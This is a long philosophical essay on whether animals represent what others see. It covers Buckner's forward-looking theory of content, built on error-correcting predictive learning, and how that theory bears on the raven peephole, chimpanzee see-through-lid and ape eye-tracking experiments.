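A better reply would be that an animal capable of all this is already reading minds. It groups situations by how animals respond to them rather than by surface resemblance, which is arguably what it means to have a notion of "looks orange". Penn and Povinelli suggested that such an ability might count as a minimal case of real mind-reading. Lurz disagreed, arguing that people may not need it for many of the mental states they ordinarily attribute to each other. Buckner makes the same objection to Lurz's own standard, since illusions play only a small part in everyday social life. The parties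 could agree on what the subordinate would do and which abilities it would use, and still disagree about whether it represents what the dominant sees.

### A sceptic about cows

Buckner thinks the dispute has always been about what it takes for one animal's state to represent another's, a question neither side has answered. He says the sceptics' argument is a special case of the distance problem, because any state matches the evidence for a thing more closely than it matches the thing itself.

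Suppose people recognise cows only by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. If someone dressed a horse of the right shape in a cow costume, played recorded moos through a hidden loudspeaker and spread the scent of manure, we would all think it was a cow. Our concept of a cow therefore correlates more reliably with these three appearances than with cows. Lurz's recipe then yields the sceptical hypothesis that people have no concept of a cow, only a concept of cow-like looks, sounds and smells. This hypothesis predicts everything the ordinary one predicts.

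Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so the recipe cannot be enough to show that chimpanzees represent only line of gaze. This argument seems right, because the recipe produces a modest rival for every ambitious content, whether or not the ambitious content is correct. Producing a rival is therefore not evidence that the rival is correct. A sceptic about chimpanzees needs a theory of representation on which people can represent cows but chimpanzees cannot represent seeing.

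But the argument gives no positive reason to think that chimpanzees represent seeing. Buckner argues that several leading theories of content would provide one. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on why it was useful. Attending to line of gaze is useful to a subordinate chimpanzee because a dominant one that sees food will fight for it. If other chimpanzees had been blind and found things with their hands, the direction of their eyes would not have mattered.

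But teleosemantics left open what the frog represents, and it seems to leave open what the chimpanzee represents too. As long as the dominant sees exactly the food in its line of gaze, a subordinate gains as much by avoiding food in that line of gaze as by avoiding food the dominant sees. Millikan's approach would presumably favour "seeing", because it bases content on what made a response succeed, while Neander's would presumably favour "line of gaze", because it bases content on what sets the response off. The theories make Buckner's diagnosis more convincing by showing how the same observations can support either description, but they do not show which description is correct.

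The phrase "represents seeing" can also mean different things. Call, one of the original experimenters, proposed in 2001 that chimpanzees have general knowledge about seeing and can apply it to new problems, but have no insight into what seeing is like for another animal. Someone who thinks that representing seeing requires such insight could accept all of Call's evidence and classify him as a sceptic about whether chimpanzees represent seeing.

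### The sceptics' best answer

A sceptic's most promising reply to the comparison with cows is that the evidence differs. People can recognise a cow by sight, sound or smell. These signs have little in common except that cows produce them, which is a reason to say that the concept is about cows. Lurz argues that seeing has only a narrow range of observable signs. If line of gaze is the one relation common to all the experiments, it is enough to explain why the chimpanzee treats the situations alike. Bergman's argument about beliefs also depended on variety. A noise on the roof and a phone call can both produce the belief that it is raining, so it was hard to find a modest content for that belief.

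This also answers a common complaint about behaviour-reading. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that explanations in terms of learned rules seem ad hoc, because each rule covers only some of the results and there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. This objection is weaker against a sceptic who appeals to line of gaze every time than against one who invents a new rule for each experiment.

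Buckner replies that line of gaze may not be a single cue. Chimpanzees take account of how another animal's body is turned, whether its gaze ends at a plausible target, whether something is in the way and what kind of barrier it is. Lurz thinks chimpanzees may perceive all this as one relation, much as people perceive a face without first listing its features. Buckner doubts that this matters, because even if the animal experiences a single relation, something still has to explain why its brain combines those particular cues.

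This reply weakens the sceptics' answer but does not refute it. All the cues on Buckner's list help establish whether there is a clear line between an eye and an object, so they are less varied than a moo and a smell. But a sceptic who gives this answer can no longer maintain that behavioural evidence is useless in principle, because if the signs are too few and too alike, experimenters can look for others. For example, they could test whether chimpanzees also take account of sounds, gestures or how well lit the food is.

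### Later experiments and the continuing disagreement

Heyes had suggested one such experiment in 1998. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles with differently coloured frames and learn that it could see through only one of them. It would then have to predict what somebody else wearing each pair could see. Experimenters have since reported positive results from similar designs, using coloured boxes with chimpanzees (Karg et al., 2015) and peepholes with ravens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some sceptics accepted these results as evidence of greater flexibility but not as a solution to the logical problem.

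Other researchers have tested whether animals can track false beliefs. Philosophers recommended such tests in 1978, because an animal can often predict a rival that shares its view of the situation without thinking about the rival's mind. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans videos of a person in a gorilla costume, who hit a man and then hid in one of two haystacks. While the man was away fetching a pole, the attacker left. The experimenters used eye-tracking to see which haystack the apes expected the man to hit when he came back. In the combined results of this experiment and a second one involving a stone and two boxes, the apes tended to look towards the place where the man would falsely believe the target to be.

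Lurz's recipe can also be adapted to this result. The apes may expect people to search for an object where it was when they last had a line of gaze to it, which is a rule about past behaviour, not belief. Heyes proposes instead that general-purpose processes, not specific to minds, produce the right predictions. A practical worry is that the study followed the logic of experiments on human infants, and several attempts to replicate those experiments have failed.

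Simple artificial neural networks have also passed some nonlinguistic tests of false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may count against the assumption that passing requires a concept of belief. That follows only if we already know that the networks lack the concept, and someone with an undemanding theory of representation could argue that they have acquired it.

The encyclopedia's account, published in December 2024, describes an impasse in which sceptics propose experiments that other sceptics reject, sometimes before anyone has carried them out. It adds that new work continues anyway. Buckner says researchers could either stop talking about representation and compare more precise models of how the animals behave, or say what they think representation requires and let others criticise it. He prefers to try the second option, starting from a proposal that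 Dretske published in 1986 and later abandoned.

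## The proposal that a learner's corrections reveal what it represents

Dretske's proposal in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" concerns what an animal could still learn. Like his later theory, it starts from function. Dretske thought biological need was the most plausible source of natural functions (Feser 2010).

He used marine bacteria as an example. Some of them carry tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into that water instead. If the magnets represent the direction of safe water, the bacteria die because of a misrepresentation, but if they represent only the direction of the local magnetic field, there is no error. The bacteria need safe water, but they reach it by following the field, so their need fits both descriptions.

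Dretske thought that more flexible animals would be different. Suppose an animal avoids a poisonous toadstool whenever it sees a certain colour or smells a certain odour. The colour and the odour are nothing alike, and each came to trigger avoidance only because the toadstool has it. This is a reason to say that the state behind the avoidance represents the toadstool. One could still insist that it represents "that colour or that odour". But an animal that goes on learning can always add another sign, as with the signs of rain, and the toadstool explains every addition.

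Buckner revived this idea in 2014. In his version, a state's content can go beyond the evidence the animal now uses, as long as the animal's needs and abilities dispose it to learn new evidence for the same thing. Dretske had given up the idea by 1988 because, as he told Buckner, he thought it could not explain how content causes behaviour. In their correspondence, Buckner insisted that Dretske had been closer to the truth in 1986.

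Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. One gap is that the ability to learn new signs may explain why the animal's state is about toadstools, but not why avoiding a harmless red leaf is a mistake. Dretske's proposal doesn't rule out that the state might be about red leaves too. It would help if the animal treated avoiding the leaf as a mistake and learned to stop.

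### Animals that notice their own mistakes

Allen and Hauser (1991) looked for the aspects of behaviour that go with human concepts, so that biologists could describe animals in mental terms without excessive anthropomorphism. In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, Allen (1999) gave error a central role. He thinks we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept of trees, for example, if it systematically tells some trees from some things that are not trees, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and, by detecting them, can learn to tell trees from other things better.

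Ordinary discrimination experiments test only the first of these conditions, and a pigeon that has learned to peck at pictures of trees might meet it by responding to patches of green. Allen argues that only an internal representation can explain how an animal detects its own errors, because the animal must compare what it first took the thing to be with what it now perceives.

Applying these conditions involves deciding beforehand what the animal's errors were about. If the pigeon stops pecking at a picture of a green car, we could say that it has corrected a mistake about trees or a mistake about which pictures lead to food. Allen's conditions are better for finding out whether an animal has some concept than for finding out which concept it has.

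Other philosophers have appealed to errors that a system can detect for itself. Buckner names Mark Bickhard, who wrote about representation in humans and machines in 1993, as one of his forerunners. David Beisecker's 1999 paper *The Importance of Being Erroneous* considered the prospects for animal minds. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski use error detection to answer a challenge from William Ramsey, who asked what job a brain state does that justifies calling it a representation. They reply that when a system checks a state against the world and acts on the result, whether the state is right or wrong affects what the system does.

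Bielecka and Miłkowski require only that the system can detect the error. Buckner also requires that it be disposed to revise the state so that the error becomes less likely. Buckner uses the direction of successive revisions to say what the state is about, whereas a detected error shows only that something was wrong.

### A fox, a duck and a decoy

Buckner describes an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck and then notices that some features it expected, such as quacking, are missing. An invented numerical example shows how the animal could learn from this.

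Suppose that a young fox has a state, N, that makes it expect quacking. Two cues trigger N: the shape of a duck and movement across the water. Each cue has a weight, which is the amount it adds to the expectation. The weight is 0.8 for shape and 0.2 for movement, so a moving duck produces an expectation of 1, while a motionless duck shape produces one of 0.8. After each encounter, the weights change by a simple rule:

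Δw = η × error × cue

Δw is the change in a weight, and η is the learning rate, which we can set at 0.25. The error is the quacking that occurred (1 or 0) minus the quacking the fox expected. The cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

The fox first meets a silent decoy, which has the shape of a duck but doesn't move. The fox expects 0.8 and gets 0, so the error is –0.8. The shape weight changes by 0.25 × –0.8 × 1 = –0.2 and falls to 0.6. The movement weight stays at 0.2, because there is no movement. The fox then meets a real duck, which moves and quacks. The fox now expects 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and gets 1, so the error is 0.2. Both weights rise by 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.25.

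If decoys and ducks go on alternating, the weights change as follows.

| Decoy-and-duck pairs met | Shape weight | Movement weight | Expectation from a decoy | Expectation from a duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The weights approach 0 and 1. At those values, a decoy would produce no expectation of quacking and a duck would produce a full one, so there would be no error to correct.

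Buckner would say that N was about ducks even when the decoy triggered it, because the fox's corrections were leading towards better contact with ducks. What mainly triggered N at the outset would suggest instead that it represented duck-shaped things, but the corrections steadily make N less responsive to decoys, which are as duck-shaped as ducks are. The example does not favour "duck" over "moving thing", since ducks are the only things on this pond that move.

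### Buckner's definition

Such corrections lead a state towards better indicating a property, which Buckner calls the state's forward-looking content. Suppose a state, N, currently indicates a configuration of features, F, in an environment, E. Its forward-looking content is the property, F+, that N is systematically likely to come to indicate better in E through properly functioning error-correction learning, "if it is revised at all".

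F is what N responds to now, which in the fox is mainly the shape of a duck. F+ is a property in the world, such as being a duck. N misrepresents when it occurs without F+, which is possible because F can be present when F+ is not.

"Systematically likely" means that a concept's content depends on which revision is overwhelmingly more likely, given what the concept responds to now and what the learner is going to meet. No single revision decides the content, and neither does whatever happens to the animal in the end. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. He thinks she already had a concept of cats and made a mistake, because a child like her will almost certainly learn to tell cats from tigers. A reviewer asked why her concept might not turn into a concept of tigers instead. Buckner accepts that it could, but the content depends on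 the more likely revision. He also accepts that a concept might be midway between two contents and most likely to split into two, perhaps at the age of three but not at five. So the definition doesn't guarantee that every state has a single content.

The condition that learning functions properly excludes changes due to brain damage, for example. It also relies a little on the history that Buckner wanted to avoid, since whether a learning mechanism functions properly presumably depends on what it evolved to do. But on his account this history doesn't determine what any particular state is about. Dan Ryder, who has also based content on prediction, thinks history does determine this. On Ryder's theory, cells in the cortex adjust until they balance their inputs against their outputs, and a cell's content comes from whatever explains how it balanced them in the past. Buckner worries that cues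 alone could explain this past success, which would leave the choice between modest and ambitious content unresolved.

Content also depends on the environment, E. On a pond with no decoys, the fox would expect a quack of 1 from every duck and get it, so the weights would never change from 0.8 and 0.2. It is unclear what E should include. If it includes only what the fox normally meets, an experimenter who brings the first decoy changes the environment and perhaps the content too. If it includes everything an experimenter might bring, the most likely revision depends on which tricks we choose to count.

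The last clause, "if it is revised at all", means that a state has its content before any revision. A fox can therefore have a state about ducks even if it dies the day after meeting its first duck, or if its state already tracks ducks perfectly and needs no revision. But the clause doesn't cover animals that can't revise their states. Fodor observed that he sometimes swats at things that only look like flies and can recover from the mistake, whereas frogs would keep snapping at pellets forever. If he is right about frogs, the state that triggers the snap has no forward-looking content.

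The frog may still have content of a simpler kind. Buckner thinks natural selection produces the most basic tier of content, simple learning from reward produces another, and correcting prediction errors produces the forward-looking tier. Language and social life may add another. This makes his theory less ambitious than it first appears, because it leaves the question of what the frog represents to other theories.

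### Errors that never come to light

A reviewer also suggested that minds may be too makeshift for this proposal to work, and that looking at how a state became stable in the past might work better. Buckner refuses to compromise, and thinks that if an agent could never become more reliable, even with good evidence of its mistakes, we should not ascribe to it any content beyond what it could discriminate at its best.

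Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers it possible that nothing in the world is coloured, in which case our experiences of colour are always wrong, and wrong in the same way. She argues that theories such as those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this, and counts it heavily against them. Buckner's theory seems to have the same difficulty. If there is no redness, learning can never bring experiences of red into better contact with it, so redness cannot be the forward-looking content of those experiences.

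Buckner could reply that his theory is about the states a whole animal uses to predict and act, and may not apply to visual experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length. Measuring them corrects our belief but doesn't change how they look. But this reply would limit the theory to states that learning can change.

Mendelovici's own theory is also forward-looking, since it makes the content of a thought depend on what the thinker would accept as its meaning after considering the alternatives. In Imogen Dickie's 2015 theory, a belief refers to the object that our ways of justifying it would tend to get right. Both theories could allow what we mean to differ from what we can now tell apart. But reflection and justification are themselves about things, and Buckner wants to explain content without assuming content of that kind. He therefore needs a mechanism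 that corrects errors without already understanding them.

### The Gluck and Myers network

The fox came with two ready-made cues and a state connected to them. To show how a brain might form such states, Buckner turns to a model that Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers published in 1993. It represents the hippocampal region, a part of the mammalian brain that is important for learning and memory, as an artificial neural network called a predictive autoencoder. The network receives a stream of information and learns to predict how the stream will continue. It does this by repeating five steps:

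1. Its input units take in the current state of the stream. In the brain this is information from all the senses, which other areas have already processed extensively.
2. A middle layer, usually called the hidden layer, recodes this information as a pattern of activity. The hidden layer has fewer units than the input layer.
3. The output units turn the hidden pattern into a prediction of the next state of the same stream.
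4. The next input arrives, and the network calculates how far it differs from the prediction.
5. Starting from the output and working backwards, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights of the connections so as to make similar errors smaller in future.

The vehicles in this network are clusters of similar patterns in the hidden layer. After a revision, a cluster counts as the same vehicle if it is the closest match to the earlier one. This lets a state keep its identity while the cues that trigger it change, as Buckner's definition requires.

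Learning to predict correctly pushes the network to represent things differently when they have different consequences. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, reported that claret and Burgundy tasted almost identical to him at first, but that small differences began to seem large as he practised telling them apart. In the network, the two wines would begin with similar hidden patterns, and correcting errors in predicting their labels would make those patterns less alike.

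The narrow hidden layer pushes the network to compress its inputs. If 100 input units feed 10 hidden ones, the network can't store every combination separately, and changing the weights for one pattern disturbs others that share those units. It can reduce its total error by giving similar patterns to things with the same consequences, which frees capacity for distinctions that matter. James wrote that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would probably not distinguish coldness from wetness.

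Compression can also be sudden. Sophocles' Oedipus has one concept of his wife and another of his mother. When he discovers that they are the same woman, he merges the two, and whatever he believed about either now applies to both. Buckner suggests that surprise speeds up such revisions through acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that briefly makes the hippocampus and cortex quicker to change. Such a merger lets an animal draw conclusions it has had no chance to learn directly. Suppose it knows that A leads to food, and then finds that A and B share several other consequences. If it merges them, it will expect food from B too, although it has never encountered B and food together.

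### Where learning settles

Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a location in a landscape, where the height of the ground is the total prediction error at that setting. Learning moves the network downhill. At the bottom of a valley, any small change would increase the error, so revisions tend to stop there or reverse themselves. In mathematics, a basin of attraction is the area from which everything runs down to the same place.

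The fox's total error, measured by adding the squares of its errors for a decoy and a duck, starts at 0.64 and falls towards 0. Its error landscape has only one valley, but a large network's can have many. F+ is the property in the environment that corresponds to the bottom of the nearest valley. A state has that property as its content once it has acquired enough of the right features for further corrections to take it to the bottom. Buckner can therefore say that a state has its content before learning ends, even if learning never ends.

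Buckner expects the valleys to correspond mostly to natural kinds, such as species, because the features of a duck, for example, regularly occur together and are therefore worth learning as a group. Martínez and Artiga appealed to such clusters when they argued that frogs and toads represent flies, but Buckner's theory also requires the animal's own learning to be moving towards the cluster.

In some environments, the error can't reach zero. Suppose a third of the motionless duck shapes on the fox's pond are real ducks, sitting still and quacking. No pair of weights can predict both the quacks of these ducks and the silence of the decoys, because the two present the same cues. The shape weight would hover around one third, rising with each sitting duck and falling with each decoy, and the fox could do better only by learning a new cue, such as feathers. Its errors would show that it was missing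 a cue, but not which one.

Buckner chose this network because it is simple and well understood. He thinks anatomy, computer models and studies of brain damage provide good evidence for its connection to the hippocampal region, but his theory relies only on the general idea that a system predicts its input and learns from failure. More ambitious theories, which treat much or all of the brain as a predictor, would be harder to use. The philosopher Andy Clark has noted that some of these models appear to encode probability distributions, which are unlike simple contents such as "apple". Researchers also disagree about whether predictive learning involves representation. A definition of what the fox's state represents will not persuade someone who thinks the weights and errors already explain everything the fox does.

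### Three objections

On Buckner's theory, what N represents depends on where the learner's corrections would lead, and the learner makes those corrections when N misrepresents. But whether N misrepresents depends on what it represents, so the account looks circular.

Buckner replies that the learning mechanism can detect an error without information about what N represents, because it compares the input it predicted with the input it received. The fox's first error came from comparing an expected value of 0.8 with the 0 it received for silence, and the calculation used no value for "duck". The predictions do involve simpler contents, such as quacking and shape, which the fox has from evolution or earlier learning. The account avoids circularity as long as some other theory can explain how states come to have those simpler contents.

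This reply works only if prediction errors differ from misrepresentations, and Buckner sometimes writes as if they were the same. He says, for instance, that states would produce no prediction errors if they indicated their forward-looking contents. But the fox's prediction can fail when N is correct, because a real duck may stay silent, and it can succeed when N is wrong, if a decoy contains a loudspeaker that quacks. Buckner's claim elsewhere is safer: a failed prediction gives the system evidence of a mistake.

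A more serious objection is that the proposal would require backwards causation. The content of the fox's state today depends on revisions that may happen far in the future, and the future cannot cause an error now. Buckner answers that the error at each step depends only on present predictions and present input. The content depends on what the fox is disposed to learn, and a disposition can exist before anything reveals it, just as a glass is fragile before it breaks.

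It is less clear whether forward-looking content itself causes anything, the worry that led Dretske to give up his early view. The weights, the cues and the silence seem enough to explain why the fox changed after meeting the decoy. Buckner answers that the theory gives misrepresentation a causal role, because evidence of misrepresentation shapes how the state changes. This seems more convincing for a long series of changes than for a single one. To explain why the shape weight keeps falling and the movement weight keeps rising, we have to mention that ducks on this pond move and quack while decoys do neither.

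The theory also allows for mistaken revisions, though someone might object that any revision the animal makes must be right if revisions determine content. According to Buckner, a mistaken revision leads to more prediction errors, which tend to undo it, so only revisions that lastingly reduce error count towards content. For example, suppose a real duck is silent when the fox first meets it. The fox expected 1 and got 0, so both weights fall by 0.25, to 0.55 and –0.05. This makes N worse at detecting ducks. But if the ducks that follow all quack, each one raises both weights equally, until they are back at 0.8 and 0.2.

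That protects the theory against a single bad revision, but not against learning that settles on the wrong property. If the fox's learning settled on some odd property that predicted quacking perfectly, none of its future errors would count against that property and, by the theory, that property would be the content of N.

### Why an outside teacher does not count

Most artificial models that learn from error are supervised, meaning that an outside signal gives the right answer. Buckner excludes supervised models from his account. A teacher could train the fox's weights by supplying a 1 for every duck and a 0 for every decoy. Because the ducks on this pond quack and the decoys don't, the errors and the weights would be the same as before. But the teacher would already have to recognise ducks, so we would need to explain how the teacher's states came to be about ducks. If we explained that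 by another teacher, the same question would arise.

Self-supervised networks, which predict parts of their own input, avoid this. The Gluck and Myers network also avoids it, because the next input shows whether its last prediction was correct.

The distinction is less sharp outside the computer. James learned to tell claret from Burgundy by predicting labels that somebody else had written. Buckner's daughter presumably learned about tigers partly because adults told her she was wrong. Both look like supervision. Buckner could reply that a label or an adult's remark is also something the learner sees or hears, and can therefore predict. The word "tiger" is then evidence, just as a quack is, and the child has to discover for herself what it goes with. This seems a reasonable way to draw the line, but it means that to tell whether learning is supervised, we have to ask whether the learner detected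 the mismatch or someone else did so for it, not just whether another person was involved.

An experimenter may therefore decide when the fox meets a decoy. The result would lose its value only if the fox relied on the experimenter to notice that something was wrong.

### A theory of content and a test for it

Buckner makes two claims that are easy to confuse, though one can accept either without the other. The first is that a state's content is the property its corrections would lead it to track better. The second is that we can find out what a state represents with a revision test, in which we give an animal evidence of its errors and see how it changes.

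Allen's work shows how someone could accept the test without the theory behind it. In his 1999 paper, he treats self-monitoring as evidence for a concept but does not require that future learning determine what the concept is about. As Allen argues in *Intentionality*, using a philosophical theory as the starting point for an experiment doesn't commit anyone to the whole theory. A follower of Millikan might hold that the fox's state is about ducks because of its history, and still regard the fox's corrections as good evidence of what that history was.

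Someone could also accept the theory and doubt a particular test. Suppose the fox stalks anything that produces an expectation above 0.5. The first three decoys produce expectations of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, so the fox stalks them all, but the fourth produces 0.48 and the fox leaves it alone. An experimenter who stopped after three decoys would report that the fox had learned nothing, although its state had been changing since the first. A fox might also leave decoys alone because it was tired or had become afraid of the pond, with no change in N. A test has to distinguish these possibilities before a change in behaviour can count for or against any content.

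Buckner sees the possibility of such tests as an advantage of his theory. Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes complained in 1994 that the claims of teleosemantics depend on how animals would have evolved in other circumstances, which psychologists can hardly investigate. Psychologists can more easily study what an animal will learn from its mistakes. They could then judge a claim about what an animal represents partly by whether it correctly predicts how the animal responds to evidence of error, as well as by what the animal does before it encounters that evidence.

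In his 2014 paper, Buckner argued that an animal that represents a property should be able to learn some new signs of it, and to combine them with signs it already uses in at least some new situations. It doesn't have to master every sign, and there need be no exact point at which it begins to represent the property. He defended this tolerance by citing an experiment on people. David Landy and Robert Goldstone found that the spacing of the symbols in an equation, and the letters chosen for its variables, affected whether undergraduates judged it valid. Even students who did well on algebra tests were affected, yet hardly anyone would conclude that those students have no concept of a valid equation.

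The theory allows for some failures to learn, so a learner's failure with one sign is difficult to interpret. Positive results are more informative, especially when the rival descriptions predict different corrections. Following Dretske's proposal, an experimenter could look for them by giving an animal a sign unlike any it has used before and seeing whether it treats the sign as evidence of the same thing as the earlier signs.

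## Experiments that give the animal a new cue

In the competition experiments, chimpanzees could rely on cues involving another animal's eyes and what was in front of them. An animal that represents seeing should also be able to learn a cue that doesn't involve eyes, and Buckner expects it to make the same predictions from the new cue as it did from the old ones.

Suppose a raven expects to lose food that another raven has watched it hide. While looking for food, it discovers that a peephole gives a view of the next room, much as an open window does. If it groups peepholes with windows, it should expect to lose food that it hides near an open peephole, even if no thief has ever used one. The link between peepholes and theft has to be new to the raven, because a raven that had already lost food to a thief at a peephole could have learned to be careful near peepholes without representing anything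 about seeing.

It is less clear how many new signs the animal must be able to learn. In 2014 Buckner required only that it learn some, but in 2022 he wrote that animals that really represent seeing should be able to learn an open-ended variety. Each experiment so far has added one sign, so at best the results show that an animal meets the weaker requirement.

### Ravens and a peephole

Ravens hide spare food and steal from one another's hiding places, or caches. When another raven is watching, they finish their caches faster and then keep away from them, since touching a cache gives away its position. In earlier experiments the raven could always see its competitor, so it might have been responding to the competitor's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tried to remove that cue in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*. Buckner co-wrote the paper, so the experiment he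 relies on most is not independent of him.

The commentary *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes the design as an adaptation of Heyes's goggles that avoids the trouble of making ravens wear them. Ten hand-raised ravens at a research station in Austria hid food in one of two adjoining rooms. The wall between the rooms had two windows, each with a wooden cover that had a peephole two centimetres wide.

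The experimenters first blocked the peepholes, put another raven next door, and recorded how each raven hid food when the windows were open and when they were closed. Then they taught each bird to use a peephole. A person in the next room called the bird's name, showed it some cheese through the hole and buried the cheese in the sand while the bird watched. The bird could then go in and search. To pass, it had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. Nine of the ten ravens passed. The other was afraid of the peepholes and took no further part.

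These nine birds had looked through the hole only from the side where they would later hide food. They had never hidden food with a peephole open or encountered a competitor at one. In the test, the next room contained a hidden loudspeaker and no raven. The loudspeaker played a raven's call just before the food arrived, the sound of wings about 30 seconds later, and another call during the second minute. Each bird had two such trials among eight ordinary ones.

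| Condition | Windows | Peepholes | The other raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | open | both closed | visible and audible |
| Non-observed | closed | both closed | audible only |
| Peephole | closed | one open | absent, but recordings played |

Bugnyar and colleagues compared how long the ravens took to finish a cache and how often they came back to improve one, because both measures had differed between the observed and non-observed conditions before the peepholes came into use. With a peephole open, the ravens finished their caches faster than in the non-observed condition (P = 0.012) and came back to improve them less often (P = 0.024). The test statistic for the first result is the largest possible with nine birds, so every bird must have been faster.

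Neither measure differed significantly between the peephole and observed conditions, and Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens behaved as though they were being watched. But the P value for caching time was 0.08 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the difference would have been significant without the correction. The evidence that the ravens distinguished an open peephole from a closed one is therefore better than the evidence that they treated an open peephole like an open window.

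The peephole condition also differed from the non-observed condition in two ways, since the peephole was open and the sounds were recordings. No condition combined the recordings with a closed peephole. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that if the recordings had seemed strange, the birds should have become cautious about everything. But the ravens kept hiding food and returned to look at their caches about as often as in the other conditions, and held back only from touching the caches.

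The ravens returned to inspect their caches without touching them, which also makes another explanation of their hurried caching less plausible, though it does not rule it out. During training an open peephole had meant that there was cheese next door, so a raven might hurry its caching because it was eager to look through. Such a bird would presumably neglect its caches altogether.

The ravens did not show a finer understanding of what a bird at the peephole could see. Only one hole was open at a time, so a raven could have hidden its food in the parts of the room that couldn't be seen from it. On average the birds made 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that was not significant. Bugnyar and colleagues regard this as a possible limit on what ravens attribute to others, though they add that nobody knows how well adult humans would do. Whether a competitor can see a cache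 depends on where the cache is, so the ravens' behaviour fits a coarser content, such as "somebody may be watching", at least as well as "somebody can see this cache".

### Chimpanzees and see-through lids

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary experience materials that looked opaque from one position but were see-through from another. Only the second of their two experiments had a positive result.

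In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a mask was either opaque or see-through when held close to the eyes. The experimenter then put the mask to her face and turned to one side. If the chimpanzees applied their own experience to her, those that had found the mask opaque should have followed her gaze less often. But the chimpanzees followed her gaze in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In a 2008 study by Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks, 18-month-old infants had passed a similar test with blindfolds. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too automatically for the test to show what they know.

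The second experiment was a contest over food. The experimenter sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee's hand reach in. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a mesh lid. While the lids were raised, the chimpanzee could see through the mesh. Once they were closed, both looked opaque from where it stood, but the experimenter could still see through the mesh. She kept her eyes down, so the chimpanzee had no gaze to follow. It had to choose the opaque box to steal the food unseen.

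The 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box in about 56% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. This small preference was statistically significant. Surprisingly, they did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent. Karg and colleagues think the task was close to the limit of what chimpanzees can do.

When the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees had no preference for the opaque box. But this control used the transparent lid, not the mesh one, so it does not directly show that chimpanzees on their own would have no preference between opaque and mesh. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a test of this kind in dogs.

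### Apes watching a film

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with the filmed false-belief test that several of them had published in 2016. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a barrier covered in white cloth. For about half the apes the cloth was opaque, and for the rest it was a mesh they could see through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance.

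All the apes then watched the same film. A man sees a character in an ape costume put an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes. He should believe that the object is still in the first box if he could not see through the barrier, and know that it has gone if he could.

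For the six seconds of the reach, the experimenters used eye-tracking to measure how long each ape looked at each box. They calculated a score:

(time on the first box − time on the second box) ÷ (time on both)

An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Apes that had found the barrier opaque scored above zero on average, meaning they looked longer at the first box. The others showed no significant preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (P = 0.033). However, 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so had no score. The groups also did not differ in which box the apes looked at first.

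Our trust in this result should depend on how reliably this kind of looking shows what an animal expects. The method comes from research on human infants, where it has two versions. In one, the actor sees the object move to the second box but doesn't see it removed, so he should search the second box, which is also where the object last was. In the other, which Kano and colleagues used, he sees neither the move nor the removal, so he should search the first box even though the object was last in the second.

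By 2019, attempts to repeat the method with infants and adults had mostly succeeded with the first version and failed with the second. In some of the failures, people looked longer at the second box. Kano and colleagues note that people may simply look at where the object last was. If so, the successes with the first version would not be evidence about belief either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2024 survey cites further reports of failed replications up to 2021.

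The record with apes is better. Kano and colleagues repeated their earlier finding with the harder version of the test, and the result held when they excluded three apes that had already taken that version. But largely the same team ran both ape studies, so an independent replication would be worth more than another success by that team. Until there is one, the film adds less to the case than the raven study does.

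### A line of sight with nobody's eyes in view

These studies largely meet Heyes's original requirement, since the animals had no gaze to read and could rely only on their own experience. However, Buckner names Lurz (2017) and Kuznar and colleagues (2020) among those the raven study did not convince, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Heyes (2017) as a sceptic.

Kano and colleagues describe the objection that most directly concerns what the animal represents. An ape near the barrier may learn only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, then apply a rule it already has about how others behave when their line of sight to an object is blocked or clear. A raven could likewise learn that an open peephole leaves a clear line between the two rooms. It would have to represent a possible line, since no eyes are in view, but not that anybody sees anything.

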